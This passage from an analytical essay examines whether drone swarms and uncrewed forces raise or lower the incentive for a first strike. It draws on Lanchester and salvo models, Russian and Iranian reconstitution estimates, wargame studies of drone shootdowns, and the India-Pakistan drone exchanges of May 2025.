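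*Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) summarises a March 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, that also used Lanchester's law to argue that large swarms of cheap drones could win through numbers. According to the article, this requires low costs, mass production and a steady supply of drones to the units using them. An enemy would therefore have a strong reason to attack the depots and vehicles that supply those units.

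### Where the square law breaks down

Lanchester's square law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at any enemy and switches targets as soon as it destroys one, and that the fight continues until one side has nothing left. It leaves out retreat, reinforcements, ammunition and differences in skill within a force. Air combat rarely fits these assumptions, because pilots often cannot find a target and aircraft in a large formation get in one another's way. Losses in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and the Korean War do not follow the square law, and massing aircraft brought no clear advantage.

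If a battle breaks up into separate duels, strength grows only in proportion to numbers. RAND's cheap force then has a strength of 950 against the elite force's 2,700 (9 × 300), and the elite force wins with about 194 aircraft left. Destroying a tenth of the swarm beforehand raises that only to 205, so an opening strike that would decide the war under the square law is barely worthwhile here. Nobody knows which law will better describe combat between autonomous swarms. Software that assigns targets across a whole swarm might bring combat closer to the square law than human pilots ever did.

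Many attack drones, such as the Geran, fly to a target and explode rather than fight other aircraft, so their effect depends on how many get through. If a defender can stop 400 drones and 500 arrive, 100 hit. Destroying 50 on the ground would reduce the force by a tenth but the hits by half. Destroying a tenth of a 2,000-drone raid would reduce the hits from 1,600 to 1,400, or by only an eighth. An early strike is again most valuable when the two sides are closely matched.

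For volleys of missiles or drones fired at ships, the salvo equations of the US naval officer Wayne Hughes, which *Drones and the Changing Character of War* discusses alongside Lanchester, may be a better guide. In their simplest form, the number of ships lost equals the number of accurate missiles that are not intercepted, divided by the number of hits needed to sink a ship. Suppose two fleets have ten ships each, and each ship fires four accurate missiles, can intercept two and sinks after two hits. If one fleet fires first, it sends 40 missiles, the enemy intercepts 20, and the other 20 sink all ten enemy ships before they can fire back. If both fleets fire at once, both are lost. If each ship can instead intercept four missiles, the first volley sinks no ships.

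This model gives the clearest reason to fear striking second. It applies where attackers have plenty of missiles or drones, defenders have few interceptors, and the targets cannot be hidden. A swarm on a ship's deck may meet all three conditions, but one scattered across the countryside does not.

### Swarms as the weapon of surprise

A swarm can also make a surprise attack more attractive. Altmann and Sauer give three reasons why autonomous weapons might tempt a government into a planned attack. Uncrewed weapons keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, which lowers the political risk, especially in democracies. They can be cheap and disposable. And swarms are hard to stop, because they can attack from many directions at once and keep working after losses. Altmann and Sauer concede that none of this is radically new on its own, and that owners are not necessarily more likely to use a weapon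 because it is cheap. But they argue that the combination gives a strong incentive to attack first.

The reasons matter to different degrees in the model. Lower casualties and lower costs reduce a swarm owner's losses in war whoever starts it, so they may tempt a government to fight for gain but need not lower its strike threshold. The difficulty of defending against swarms does change the threshold. If a swarm can destroy much of the enemy's force in a surprise attack, its owner's F falls, and S rises if the rival has such a swarm too.

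Whether a swarm is worth destroying before it is used therefore depends heavily on how much damage it can do. The smallest drones carry a few hundred grams at most, so Altmann and Sauer expect them to matter mainly against leaders and delicate equipment such as antennas, sensors and air intakes, but larger drones can do more. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, argues that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to concentrate forces, and that swarms can restore the offensive when commanders have a clear plan for using them. That would strengthen the case for attacking first, though swarms that make an offensive succeed in the middle of a war may not be able to disarm an opponent at its start.

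Nuclear forces are the most worrying target. James Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), treated swarms as counterforce weapons, which here means weapons for destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. Swarms could search for mobile missile launchers and their command systems, hunt submarines, or help missiles get through defences. They could also jam or destroy radars and air defences to clear the way for a disarming attack. A weaker nuclear state that saw its defences collapsing under an apparently conventional attack might feel it had to fire its nuclear weapons or lose them.

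Submarines are the hardest targets for drone swarms. Johnson reports doubts that small drones' sensors could reliably detect a deeply submerged submarine, that the drones' batteries would last, or that even large numbers of drones could cover the areas where missile submarines patrol. Drones with enough range to follow a submarine were also too slow to keep up. But drones might not need to search the whole ocean, because they could wait at narrow passages or near ports. The retired British rear admiral John Gower also thought that a fairly even spread of sensors might support a workable search plan in open water.

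Johnson concludes that the belief that a swarm could carry out such an attack would be destabilising even if it were false. For example, US underwater drones meant for use only against China's attack submarines might make Chinese commanders fear for their small fleet of missile submarines. That fear is plausible, but a frightened government would not necessarily fire nuclear weapons. Retaliation would still be ruinous, which keeps F close to S. The government would also have less drastic options, such as sending more submarines to sea or moving its launchers.

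The threatened state could also attack the swarm. Underwater drones need a port or a ship to support them, and a conventional strike on a few such places might seem worthwhile to protect a nuclear arsenal. The more dangerous a swarm is to an enemy's most valued forces, the more the enemy gains by destroying it early. The swarm's owner therefore has more reason to base it where a first strike will fail.

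### Basing and launch

Large fixed bases can be hard to destroy. In October 2026, Chapple's *Why Russia's Central Crimean Drone Base Is Hard For Ukraine To Destroy* described how Russia had turned an airfield in Crimea into a drone launch hub that Ukraine had been unable to put out of action. Militarnyi reported that Russia has also built two rings of anti-drone lattice towers around its Geran factory at Alabuga. With such defenses, an attacker has to use more weapons, but many drones are still in one place, so a successful attack would destroy many of them.

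Hiding drones in trucks and shipping containers does more to remove the pressure, because an attacker has to find each one. Ukraine showed how far such launches can reach in 2025, when it struck dozens of parked Russian bombers in an attack that Forecast International called unprecedented. Autonomous aircraft are well suited to dispersal. According to RAND, as cited by ScienceBlog, an owner can store them for years and test them occasionally, much like missiles, because no pilots need to train in them. An owner could leave ten in a container with a small crew and add empty containers as decoys to waste an attacker's missiles.

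Motherships reverse some of this, because destroying one before it releases its drones destroys them all. Small drones have little power on board, so Altmann and Sauer expect larger vehicles to carry them close to their targets, as US Navy jets did in a test with Perdix drones. Aircraft used as motherships also need airfields, where they can be attacked. Newdick (2026), in *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In "Greatest Hits" Video*, reports Ukraine's claim that its drones struck at least 15 Russian aircraft at airfields in 2025. A ship can launch drones from unexpected places, but an enemy or even a coastguard can stop it. Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn (2026), in *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe*, report that in late September 2025 French authorities seized the tanker *Boracay*, which they suspected of involvement in launching drones over Denmark.

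Scattered drones can still depend on a single control station. In January 2025 the Swedish armed forces presented software from the defence company Saab that lets soldiers control up to 100 drones, according to Forecast International. If a swarm of that size cannot fight without its controllers, destroying their station may be as effective as destroying all 100 drones. Spare stations reduce this weakness. Greater autonomy can remove it, but the owner may then be unable to call off an attack.

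Dispersing drones during a crisis can itself cause alarm. A rival that sees loaded trucks leaving a depot may conclude that an attack is coming, and it has a last chance to strike while most of the drones are still together. An owner can avoid this by keeping its drones dispersed in peacetime, but it then has to pay for more guards, maintenance crews and secure communications, and its rival can no longer confirm that the drones are in storage by checking a few depots.

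## Does quick replacement of losses make a disarming strike pointless?

A disarming strike aims to destroy an enemy's forces before the enemy can use them. Spreading drones over many sites protects them from such a strike. Reconstitution limits what the strike achieves, because the victim rebuilds its force from stocks, repair or new production. If the victim can do this within days, the attacker gains little from surprise and the victim loses less by not striking first.

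In the model, quick replacement raises the attacker's F and lowers the victim's S, which moves both thresholds towards 1. In the earlier example, storing drones in a single depot cut the attacker's threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 and the owner's from 0.6 to 0.46. If the owner could replace most of the drones in time, the attacker's F might recover from 40 to 55 and the owner's S might fall from 130 to 105, which would raise the attacker's threshold to 0.55 and the owner's to 0.57.

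### How long recovery takes

The simplest estimate divides the losses by daily output:

Recovery time = drones lost ÷ drones made per day

A country that loses 6,000 drones and makes 500 a day needs 12 days to replace them. Whether that is quick enough depends on how long the war lasts. An attacker that can seize an island in three days will face at most 1,500 replacements, a quarter of what it destroyed. In a six-month war, the same strike destroys the equivalent of about 7 percent of the drones the country makes during the war.

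The estimate also assumes that the owner saves every new drone. But a country at war uses up attack drones every day and can rebuild its stock only from the surplus:

Recovery time in wartime = drones lost ÷ (drones made per day − drones used per day)

| Made per day | Used per day | Time to replace 6,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 12 days |
| 500 | 300 | 30 days |
| 350 | 300 | 120 days |
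| 300 | 300 | Never |

When the country uses 300 drones a day, a 30 percent cut in output makes recovery take four times as long. Even in the last row, it can still fire 300 drones a day, but it has lost the ability to launch thousands at once. That loss matters a great deal against a defender that can stop 400 drones a day but not 6,000 in one night.

### What Ukraine and Russia can replace

In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). A month earlier, a senior defence ministry official had spoken of four million (Korshak, 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*). The two men may have been counting different things, but output is growing. By October, the ministry's purchasing agency had received almost 3.7 times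 as many drones as in the same period of 2025, although purchases are not the same as national production (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

Even production of four million drones a year is about 11,000 a day, enough to replace 6,000 in 13 hours. But most of these are small craft for use near the front. They can make a ground breakthrough harder but cannot retaliate against an enemy hundreds of kilometres away, so replacing them quickly does little to raise a distant attacker's F.

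Long-range drones are much scarcer. In August 2026 Zelensky said that Ukraine was averaging 300 a day and aimed for 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Militarnyi treats the 300 as production, although Zelensky could also have meant launches. If Ukraine makes 300 a day, it would need 20 days to replace 6,000 lost drones if it stopped launching them. But the French analyst Clément Molin estimated in April that Ukraine was launching 237 a day into Russia, and if it kept doing so, replacement would take about 95 days.

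NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* reports the detailed estimates for Russia that Ukrainian military intelligence gave in October 2026. Russia was making about 10,000 drones a month, including roughly 6,000 attack drones as well as reconnaissance drones and unarmed decoys. Dividing each reserve by monthly output shows how long Russia would need to rebuild it from nothing, if it fired none in the meantime.

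| Weapon | Reserve | Made per month | Time to replace the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran attack drones | 6,200 | 6,000 | 1 month |
| Iskander-M ballistic missiles | 115 | 65 | Just under 2 months |
| Kalibr cruise missiles | 450 | 29 | 16 months |
| Zircon hypersonic missiles | 120 | 4.3 | 28 months |
| Onyx anti-ship missiles | 600 | 7.9 | More than 6 years |

A strike on the Gerans would give Ukraine a month's relief at most, while a strike on the Onyx missiles might remove them for the rest of the war. Fast replacement therefore protects only part of an arsenal, and an enemy would do better to start with the weapons that take years to rebuild.

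These figures are one belligerent's estimates of the other, and other estimates differ widely. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* puts jet-powered production at 2,000 a month, half of NV's figure, and counts about 10,000 piston-engined drones in store. If Russia makes 2,000 piston-engined drones a month, as NV reports, it would need five months to replace that store.

NV also found that Russia's missile reserves barely changed between mid-July and October, despite heavy attacks in the autumn. Russia was evidently firing missiles about as fast as it made them. If Ukraine destroyed the reserves, Russia would have to fire fewer missiles to rebuild its stock.

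### Iran after the strikes

Iran is the nearest thing to a test of whether a force can recover from an attempt to disarm it. Israel attacked in June 2025, and Kasapoğlu's *Between Attrition and Adaptation* reports that Iran fired more than 570 ballistic missiles and over a thousand drones in 12 days of fighting. Israel said it had destroyed more than half of Iran's missile launchers. Yet by the time the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, Iran reportedly had more missiles than before the first war, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran*. Rebuilding in eight months did not deter the second attack and may even have encouraged it, since Iran's missile force was one of the main targets.

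The new strikes reduced Iran's fire quickly. According to The Express Tribune (2026), US Central Command reported an 80 percent drop in missile and drone attacks, and ballistic missile launches at Gulf targets levelled off at about 21 a day. By mid-March, Israel had destroyed or disabled between 260 and 290 of an estimated 410 to 440 launchers, according to a senior Israeli military official cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *The War in Iran* (2026).

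Iran's launchers mattered more than its missiles. JINSA's *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* (2026), from a Washington institute that focuses on Israel's security, called launchers the scarcest link in the launch chain. CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* notes that American assessments reported after the spring fighting found Iran still had 70 percent of its missiles, but only 40 percent of its drones. A country short of launchers cannot fire more by building more missiles. How quickly a country recovers depends on how quickly it can replace whatever is in shortest supply, whether launchers, fuel or trained crews.

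Armstrong (2026) counts about 450 Iranian missile attacks on Israel in the first four weeks and finds that the rate fell rapidly after the first weekend but did not reach zero. In early March, JINSA had predicted that Iran could lose the ability to fire its medium-range missiles at Israel within days to a week.

A ceasefire on 8 April gave Iran time to recover. Intelligence assessments described in South China Morning Post's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026) found that Iran restocked during its first eight weeks, probably with some Russian-made weapons. Fighting resumed on 8 July. Satellite images from later that month showed that Iran was quickly rebuilding at underground missile bases and production sites, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026). On 30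 August Iran answered an American strike by firing missiles at US military sites in Jordan. We can't infer much from one exchange about whether Iran could again fire at the rate it did on the war's opening weekend.

Croucher (2026) reports in *How Iran can still build missiles* that by November 2026 Iran was making up to 50 ballistic missiles a month, roughly half the prewar rate. Kasapoğlu counts more than 2,000 launches in the recent fighting, which would take over three years to replace at that pace. Kasapoğlu expects Iran's drone industry, which is modular and dispersed, to recover far faster. But Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, separates assembly from industrial recovery. Iran might assemble hundreds or even thousands of weapons from stored parts, but the attackers struck more than 20 drone industry sites, and Lamson expects rebuilding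 the industry that makes the parts to take much longer. Ben Ari (2026), in *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*, relays an October report that Iran had already rebuilt factories, but the White House disputed it.

Nobody outside Iran seems to know how many missiles it has left. Israel put the prewar stock at up to 2,500. Subtracting the 2,000 or so that Iran fired leaves about 500, or fewer if air strikes destroyed any. Yet American officials' low-confidence estimate for November was 1,500 to 2,500. Iran may have started with more than Israel thought, or imported or assembled more since. Either way, two of the world's best-informed militaries could not tell how far they had disarmed Iran.

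The strikes were useful to the attackers because they cut Iran's fire when it mattered most to them, but they failed as a lasting solution. The United States and Israel controlled the skies over Iran and could return day after day to hit launchers that had survived, so a weaker attacker might not achieve as much. Between evenly matched rivals, the side that struck first might get only one good chance, and the other side could rebuild with less interference.

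### Factories as the new first targets

An attacker that cannot keep its enemy's stores empty may strike the factories that fill them. Russian drone production is concentrated in the Alabuga economic zone in Tatarstan, according to NV. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked plans for a carbon-fibre plant in the same region that could supply material for 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise Russia's output of Geran-type drones by 78 percent by 2029. The plant would help Russia replace losses faster, but it would also give Ukraine a single target whose loss would affect the whole industry. Iran appears to have planned for such losses. CSIS cites leaked documents from an Iranian defence company alleging that every drone plant has two replacement sites.

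Other parts of the supply chain are in countries that neither side wants to attack. Kasapoğlu (2026) warns in *The Rise Of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar In Ukraine's Drone Campaign* that Ukraine's drones depend heavily on Chinese motors, battery cells, sensors and rare earths. Russia cannot bomb a battery factory in China, but the Chinese government could stop the exports. Iran buys parts and machine tools abroad through layers of front companies, and Croucher attributes its continuing missile production to these imports and to parts it stored before the war. Stored parts let a country keep building for a while after its suppliers are cut off, but once they run out, its recovery time depends on other countries' decisions.

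Factories probably create less incentive to strike first than drone depots do, because drones can leave a depot but a factory stays where it is. Bombing a factory in the second week of a war prevents almost as much later production as bombing it on the first day, and its owner cannot save it by attacking early. The incentive to strike first is stronger if only a surprise attack has a good chance of getting past the factory's air defences, or if the owner would move its machinery to hidden sites once war began.

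### Longer wars and bolder governments

If an enemy can replace its losses, an attacker has to win before the new weapons arrive or keep striking for as long as the enemy keeps building them. The American and Israeli campaign of spring 2026 lasted nearly six weeks, and the fighting resumed three months later. The prospect of a long war should discourage a government from attacking, but a government that thinks it can win quickly may plan a larger opening attack to make sure it does.

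Long wars also use up weapons that nobody can replace quickly. In the 12 days of June 2025, US forces fired more than 150 THAAD missile defence interceptors, about a quarter of the American stock, and Kasapoğlu estimates that replenishing such stocks could take years. Dar (2026), in *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics*, argues that a defender that uses up its stocks faster than its industry can refill them must eventually accept more risk or escalate. One side's ability to replace cheap drones can therefore push the other towards a bigger war. This pressure builds during a conflict, so it has little effect on the decision to strike first in a crisis.

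A government confident that it can rebuild may also be more willing to risk a confrontation, even if its strike threshold stays the same. Evidence for this is thin. After the strikes, Iran dropped its self-imposed 2,000-kilometre limit on missile range and threatened US bases in Europe, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes*. That might reflect confidence, but a government expecting more air strikes has other reasons to sound defiant.

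Reconstitution discourages a first strike only if the potential attacker expects it. In March 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could no longer produce ballistic missiles. In April the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that Iran could no longer build missiles, launchers or drones. Both may have been more cautious in private. But a leader who believes that one campaign can end an enemy's production will set F too low and may attack an enemy that can recover. The enemy could correct this mistake by revealing its backup factories and stores of parts, but the attacker would then know where they are.

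## Do uncrewed forces make it easier or harder to wait?

A government whose forces could survive a first strike, or recover from one, still has to keep them ready for as long as a crisis lasts. This wears out crews and machines, and leaders who appear to be doing nothing lose support at home. The model has so far left out these burdens. Taking people out of the machines eases some of them, but it also makes governments more willing to send machines out and to shoot at each other's.

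### The cost of a standoff

Let G be the cost of a standoff that ends without an attack. A government that waits now suffers S with probability p and G otherwise:

Expected cost of waiting = p × S + (1 − p) × G

The lower this cost, the higher the payoff to waiting. Striking looks cheaper when F is less than the expected cost of waiting, which happens when p is above a new threshold:

Strike threshold = (F − G) / (S − G)

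If G is zero, the threshold is F/S, as before. With F at 60 and S at 100, raising G from 0 to 20 lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5. The table keeps S at 100 and varies the other two costs.

| Cost of the standoff (G) | Threshold if F = 30 | Threshold if F = 60 | Threshold if F = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 40 | Strikes even if p = 0 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

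A burdensome standoff is most dangerous where striking first is already attractive. When F is 90, even a G of 40 makes little difference. When F is 30, the same G makes war look better than waiting, even to a government that is sure no attack is coming. That government would be fighting to end the standoff rather than out of fear of an attack, so the war would not be preemptive.

A government could also end the standoff by backing down. G can never exceed what it would lose that way, so a government under strain will often make concessions before it considers war. The danger is greatest when leaders have staked so much on the dispute that backing down looks nearly as bad as fighting.

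### Endurance and readiness

Uncrewed weapons can wait without anyone aboard getting tired or needing relief. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the ability to loiter over a target or battlefield among the main features of armed drones. Some weapons at sea can wait far longer. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, gives the example of the American CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule that stays underwater until it detects the sonar signature of an enemy ship.

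Endurance also reduces the number of machines a government needs to keep a post covered. Suppose an aircraft can fly for 24 hours, spends four of them travelling to and from its post, and then needs 12 hours of maintenance. It is on station for 20 hours out of every 36, so two aircraft can cover the post with time to spare. Suppose instead that a small drone flies for 40 minutes, spends ten of them travelling, and then takes 80 minutes to recharge. Covering one post takes four of these drones and 48 launches a day. These numbers are invented, but they show why a force of drones with short flight times can be cheap to buy but expensive to keep ready.

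Taking the crew out of an aircraft does not remove the need for staff, since each Predator drone needs several operators working in shifts on the ground. Leys describes CODE, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which one person would oversee a group of drones. The reduction in staff therefore comes mostly from autonomy rather than from removing the crew.

One-way attack drones are cheap to store, but a government that launches them to show resolve has a few hours before they must hit something or run out of fuel. If it launches reusable drones instead, it can still change its mind and order them home.

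One side's endurance can also raise the other's G. If a rival's drones circle near the border day and night, air defence crews have to stay alert and may fire expensive missiles at cheap targets. A defender with 600 interceptors that fires 30 a day at these drones will run out in 20 days. As its stock shrinks, S rises too, because an attack would do more damage. Dar recommends using guns and other cheap defences where possible and saving the best missiles for the most dangerous targets. In a crisis that lasts only a week, the strain would probably be slight.

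When both governments can easily leave their forces facing each other for months, they have more time to negotiate but less reason to hurry. Each extra day also brings another chance of a collision or a mistaken shot.

### Losses that nobody mourns

Part of G is political. If an enemy kills a country's soldiers during a standoff, a leader who does nothing may look weak or callous. Losing a machine creates less demand for revenge, so the leader can keep waiting with less political damage.

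Leys illustrates this with an American F-35 fighter patrolling disputed islands in the South China Sea alongside four autonomous escorts. A Chinese drone harasses the patrol. One of the escorts is too close to the F-35 to fire safely, so it rams the drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness, and both send more uncrewed patrols. But Leys thinks the governments would probably be less likely to escalate than if either had lost a pilot.

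As evidence, Leys contrasts two incidents from 2016. In January Iran detained ten US Navy personnel in the Persian Gulf, which caused an outcry in the United States. In December China seized a US Navy underwater drone, and the public hardly reacted. The comparison is better evidence about public anger than about the risk of war, since the detention of the sailors did not lead to fighting either.

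*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) recounts two incidents on the border between Turkey and Syria that allow a closer comparison. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The governments and the location were the same, but the jet was worth more than the drone, as well as having a crew. Russia could also deny that the drone was Russian, which is much harder to do when a pilot has been killed.

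Iran gave the United States a harder test on 20 June 2019, when it shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk. The drone cost $130 million, and the two countries were already in a tense dispute over the nuclear deal that President Trump had abandoned. The World (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. Trump said that a person on board "would have made a big, big difference", and the United States retaliated with a cyberattack. But he also said that he had called off air strikes minutes before they were due, because the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The absence of a crew seems to have affected the decision, but the United States still came close to launching the strikes.

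Deaths do not make retaliation certain, either. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed all 31 people aboard, the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack.

Autonomy may give leaders another excuse for restraint, but an unexplained malfunction helps only when the injured side wants to avoid escalation. In one of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet and Moscow blames faulty targeting software. Nobody can check this, but the United States can use the doubt to resist Turkish demands for military action. In another scenario, an American drone and a Chinese radar destroy each other along with the records of what happened, and each government blames the other.

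### The shootdown experiment

Incidents like these differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the crew. In autumn 2017 Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist and US Air Force officer, ran wargames to isolate it. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*). Each team played a US planning cell helping a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia.

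Every team learned that a Katunian missile had brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose crew of four had died. The teams then had 30 minutes to plan a response.

| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
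| Main response | Diplomacy, escorts, higher alert or a show of force | Strikes on Katunian targets |
| Planned a military recovery | 1, and only if it was easy | 2 |

The result is remarkable for such a small experiment. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three with the dead crew is one in 35.

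The discussions help explain the choice. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed it was "not going to war over a Predator". They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they looked for ways to show resolve without killing anyone. Players who had lost a crew spoke more angrily, but also argued that strikes were necessary to prevent further shootdowns. Even they tried to limit the damage, for example by choosing targets where few Katunians would die.

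The games compared the loss of a drone with the loss of a crewed aircraft in which four people died, so they could not separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of the deaths. Lin-Greenberg addressed this in a survey of 158 US officers, using scenarios in which the pilot of the crewed aircraft died, was captured or escaped. In all three cases, officers on average favoured a stronger response to the loss of the crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone.

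The experiments have important gaps. All the players were on the American side, facing a weaker state called Katunia, and no civilian leaders took part. Nobody played Katunia, so the teams never had to react to its next move. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if the enemy keeps shooting drones down, especially when the owner has few of them. The experiments are good evidence about the response to a single loss, but a long standoff may involve dozens of losses.

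### More patrols and more shots

If governments expect to suffer less from losing a machine than a person, they will send machines where they would not have sent people. In his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) asked 78 officers whether they would attack a rival's chemical weapons laboratory, telling all of them that the attacking force faced a 50 percent chance of coming under fire. Sixty-three percent would attack with drones, 31 percent with a crewed bomber and 8 percent with ground forces.

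Among 303 members of the American public, the type of force made no clear difference. A larger survey of 1,609 adults found more support for drones than for other forces, but the chance of success mattered far more. These results are somewhat reassuring about public enthusiasm, but officers draw up the options that leaders see in a crisis.

In another wargame, seven teams chose aircraft for a reconnaissance flight along the Katunian border. The drone and the crewed plane could collect similar intelligence. Six teams sent only the drone, and the seventh sent both. One player liked the drone's ability to keep watching the same spot, and another suggested using it as bait to test how the Katunians would react. Four teams thought Katunia would be more likely to shoot at a drone than at a crewed aircraft.

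Some evidence outside the games supports that expectation. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025) notes that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory. When three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. In RAND's 2020 wargame, too, China fired on uncrewed aircraft before the first deaths raised the stakes.

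*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017) describes a survey that asked experts and the public about sending an aircraft into a contested area, shooting down an intruder and retaliating for a loss. Half the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. According to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, almost 70 percent were willing to deploy drones in contested territory.

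Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous". Whether that reduces the overall risk of war depends on how much more common the crises become. If crewed patrols lead to ten clashes a year, each with a 2 percent chance of starting a war, the chance of war in a year is about 18 percent. If uncrewed patrols cut the danger of each clash to 0.2 percent but raise the number of clashes to 50, the yearly chance falls to about 10 percent. With 200 clashes, it rises to 33 percent. The wargames give some idea of how the danger of a single clash changes, but nobody has good figures for how many more clashes there would be.

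### Weak tripwires

The expendability of uncrewed forces may also weaken deterrence. Countries sometimes station troops on an ally's soil in numbers too small to stop an invasion, a force strategists call a tripwire. Schelling argued that such troops deter an attack because their deaths would make it very hard for their government to stay out of the war.

Leys imagines Congress pressing the Pentagon to replace American soldiers on the border between North and South Korea with robotic sentries. The robots might fight just as well, but an American president could more easily decide not to avenge them. North Korea might then expect to fight South Korea alone. If that expectation lowered its F from 90 to 70, with S at 100 and G at zero, its threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. South Korea might also lose confidence in American protection and build more weapons of its own, possibly including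 nuclear ones.

Restraint is useful after an accident but harmful when an ally is relying on retaliation. If Washington would not go to war over a lost Predator, an enemy may reasonably doubt that it would go to war over a destroyed sentry robot.

The problem arises only if the soldiers leave. Robots that fight alongside them could make a tripwire stronger. Leys also considers robots that would strike North Korea automatically and ignore any order to stop, but a software fault or a large military exercise could then start the war they were supposed to prevent.

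### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck nine sites there with cruise missiles and other weapons. Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian jets in response. In the exchange that followed, the two countries used drones to damage each other for the first time.

The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan. On the night of 7 May Pakistan appears to have sent waves of mostly basic drones towards fifteen places in India. The next morning India attacked Pakistani air defences with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones, and announced that it had responded "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Both sides launched more drones that night. On the night of 9 May they turned to heavier weapons. India hit at least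 eleven military sites, including an air base near the capital, and Pakistan fired ballistic missiles. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May after American mediation.

The drones arguably helped both governments hold back. After the cruise missiles and air battle of 7 May, both sides used weapons with much smaller warheads for two nights. Neither seems to have sent a crewed aircraft across the border at any point. Fewer than 200 people died in the four days, many of them from shelling in Kashmir. An expert quoted in the BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* described drones as a lower-level option than fighter jets or heavy missiles.

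However, the targets were becoming more serious. India's first strikes had avoided Pakistan's armed forces, but its drones attacked radars that protected Pakistan from air attack. Destroying them would reduce India's losses if India started a larger war (its F) and raise Pakistan's losses if Pakistan waited (its S). If India's F fell from 60 to 50 and Pakistan's S rose from 100 to 115, India's threshold would drop from 0.6 to 0.5 and Pakistan's from 0.6 to 0.52.

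The actual effect may have been smaller. The drones knocked out very few air defence systems for the number launched, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*. According to the Stimson Center paper, they may still have weakened Pakistan's defences, partly because radar crews may have switched off their equipment to avoid attracting the drones.

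Deniability also caused trouble. Lin-Greenberg expects deniability to help leaders ignore drone losses, but Pakistan denied attacks that it had probably made. To Pakistanis who believed the denial, India's reply on 8 May looked like new aggression against Lahore and Karachi, their two largest cities. A Pakistani military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg 2025) claims that drone attacks are less likely to offend a target state's honour, which fits poorly with this reaction.

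The drone exchanges also gave the two sides no obvious place to stop. An Indian air marshal said that the "relentless" drone attacks had persuaded India's leaders to strike where it would hurt. Pakistan's motives on the last night are less clear. Less than an hour before India's actual strikes began, Pakistan's spokesman announced an Indian missile attack for which there is no evidence. Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for firing its own missiles, or it may have misread signs that India was about to attack, which would be the closest the crisis came to preemption.

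There is no similar crisis without drones to compare this one with, so nobody can say whether they delayed the missile strikes or helped cause them. The longer-term effect is easier to see. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Strategic Use of Drones in Pakistan–India Irregular Warfare*, India and Pakistan now use drones constantly along the line that divides Kashmir. Basrur, writing for India's Observer Research Foundation, calls drones a relatively restrained form of escalation but warns that frequent small strikes could become normal and escalate.

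### Forces that can afford to wait

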